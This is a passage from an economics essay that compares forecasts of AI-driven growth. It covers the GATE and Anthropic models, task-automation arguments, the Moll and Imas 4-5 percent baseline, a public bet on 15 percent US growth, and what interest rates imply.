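The difference in σ explains little of the gap. The share of work AI can take over matters more, and in GATE, computing power can eventually automate everything, including physical work. GATE's default corresponds to a σ of about 0.61, compared with 0.5 in the Anthropic model. If machines do 30 percent of tasks in unlimited quantity and people move to the rest, output doubles with a σ of 0.5 and rises about 2.5-fold with a σ of 0.61. If machines do 60 percent of tasks, output rises about sixfold with the lower σ and tenfold with the higher.

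Investment is the other big difference. GATE assumes a planner who knows how valuable AI will become, and in 2025 the planner's best choice is to invest about $25 trillion in it. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that the five largest builders of data centres spent $448 billion on all their capital projects that year, less than a fiftieth as much. Real investors don't know what AI will earn, and suppliers of chips and power equipment could not have filled orders that large.

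The forecast of 30 percent growth by 2035 is therefore better read as what could happen if nobody hesitated to invest. Erdil himself does not expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years, and thinks such growth will take longer.

### The case for growth of 10 to 30 percent

Korinek and Suh give one of the clearest arguments for growth above 10 percent. They rank tasks by how much computation they take, and assume that AI can do any task below a threshold that rises exponentially. If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, the threshold eventually passes it. Machines can then do every task, labour stops being scarce, and growth rises to about 18 percent a year. But if there is always a more complex task for people to do, growth stays close to normal.

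Their argument relies on human abilities having a limit that computers can pass. Because they assume a σ below one, it does not rely on machine-made goods replacing whatever people still make. Recent progress in mathematics makes it seem likely that computers can pass such a limit, but computation may be a poor measure of difficulty for jobs such as nursing, where a machine also needs a body and the patient's trust.

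In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with the economist Matt Clancy, Tamay Besiroglu argues that another acceleration in growth would have historical precedent. Growth sped up greatly after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution, and countries catching up with richer ones have grown at double-digit rates many times. Clancy argues that a model becomes less reliable the further it moves from the conditions it was built to explain, because simplifications that were harmless under those conditions may stop being harmless.

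Catch-up growth is the more useful of Besiroglu's precedents. China and South Korea could build and reorganise quickly because they knew which methods worked. A rich country would be in a similar position if AI could supply it with many proven methods, although old equipment and established interests would hinder it more. This makes growth of around 10 percent believable, but it gives much less support for 30 percent, which no large economy has managed even by copying.

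People in the AI industry give figures across this range. Moll and Imas report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested 10 to 15 percent a year, and that Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" allows for 30 percent or more. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent with no robots and almost no contribution from faster research, but 30 percent for a decade would almost certainly require machines that do physical work and build more machines.

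### The case for 4 to 5 percent

Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep improving explosively, but they consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than anything above 10 percent. They do not present this baseline as a maximum or a forecast. They argue that double-digit growth would require all of the following: fast automation across the economy, continued heavy spending on what machines make, buyers and investment for the extra output, no ruinous cyberattacks, and explosive technological progress from automated research.

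Fast automation and continued spending are the hardest conditions to satisfy. US statistics show only a small gain from AI so far, and spending has moved towards services for decades as goods became cheaper. A lack of buyers looks less serious because, as with the BIS's argument about demand, firms have strong incentives to automate anyway and governments can redistribute income.

But growth above 10 percent does not need all five conditions. Anthropic's extreme scenario doesn't rely on explosive research, and AI does less than a third of people's work in it. The list is more convincing as a set of requirements for growth that stays above 10 percent for many years. Even then, the chance of meeting all five depends on whether they tend to occur together. For example, very capable AI would make both fast automation and fast research more likely, though it could also make cyberattacks worse.

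Moll and Imas suggest that people who forecast very fast growth may be extrapolating from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy. Programmers see AI transform their work, but most people don't work in software. Economists could make the opposite mistake by giving too much weight to 150 years of steady growth.

#### The bet

In August 2026, Moll and four other people agreed on the social network X to bet on US growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15 percent within a single year before the end of 2033. Otherwise, Moll and Andrew Ho win. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 and Moll's staked $240,000, so both sides would break even on average if the chance of such growth were 20 percent.

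Growth counts only from the highest GDP per person reached at least a year earlier, so a recovery from a deep recession does not qualify. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics one day count AI systems. All payments rise with inflation.

MacAskill's side presumably thinks its chance of winning is higher than the 20 percent implied by the odds, and Moll's side thinks it is lower. The bet is a poor test of Moll and Imas's baseline. If growth were 10 percent a year from 2028 to 2033, Americans would be 77 percent richer and the article would have been badly wrong, but Moll would still win the bet. Under Anthropic's extreme scenario, MacAskill's side would win by about one percentage point.

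### What interest rates imply

Bond prices also contain information about expected growth. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more interest. A standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, is:

r = ρ + θg

Here ρ (rho) measures people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and θ (theta) measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to a lean present and a rich future. If ρ is 1 percent and θ is 1, raising expected growth from 2 to 15 percent raises the interest rate from 3 to 16 percent.

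In 2025, long-term inflation-protected US government bonds paid roughly 2 to 2.5 percent a year, so investors were clearly not counting on explosive growth. But low rates are weaker evidence that they thought it impossible. If investors were certain that growth would be 2 percent for ten years and then 15 percent for twenty, a bond that makes a single payment after 30 years should pay 11.7 percent a year, compared with 3 percent if growth were sure to stay at 2 percent. If they gave the faster growth a one-in-five chance, and otherwise expected growth to stay at 2 percent, the bond should pay only about 3.7 percent.

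This is because the bond keeps its full value to investors in the four cases out of five where nothing unusual happens. A difference of 0.7 points is hard to detect, because government borrowing, central banks and data centre construction also move interest rates. Bond prices are therefore good evidence that investors were not confident of explosive growth, but weak evidence about whether they gave it the 20 percent chance at which the bet breaks even.

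A rise in rates would be ambiguous too, because people have little reason to save whether they expect rapid growth or fear that AI will kill them. But Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in 2025 that long-term US yields fell, on average, after major AI models came out in 2023 and 2024. Investors may have lowered their expectations of growth, or come to think that extreme outcomes of either kind were less likely.

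The same formula gives reason to doubt Anthropic's extreme scenario. In that scenario, growth rises by 13 percentage points, but the return on capital rises only from 6.5 to 8.3 percent a year. If people expected such growth to continue, they would want to spend more now and would lend only at much higher rates. Companies would then build less. Korinek and colleagues plan to add this link between expected growth and interest rates to a later version, and say it could raise the return on capital substantially. It would probably also shrink the 32 percent gain in GDP.
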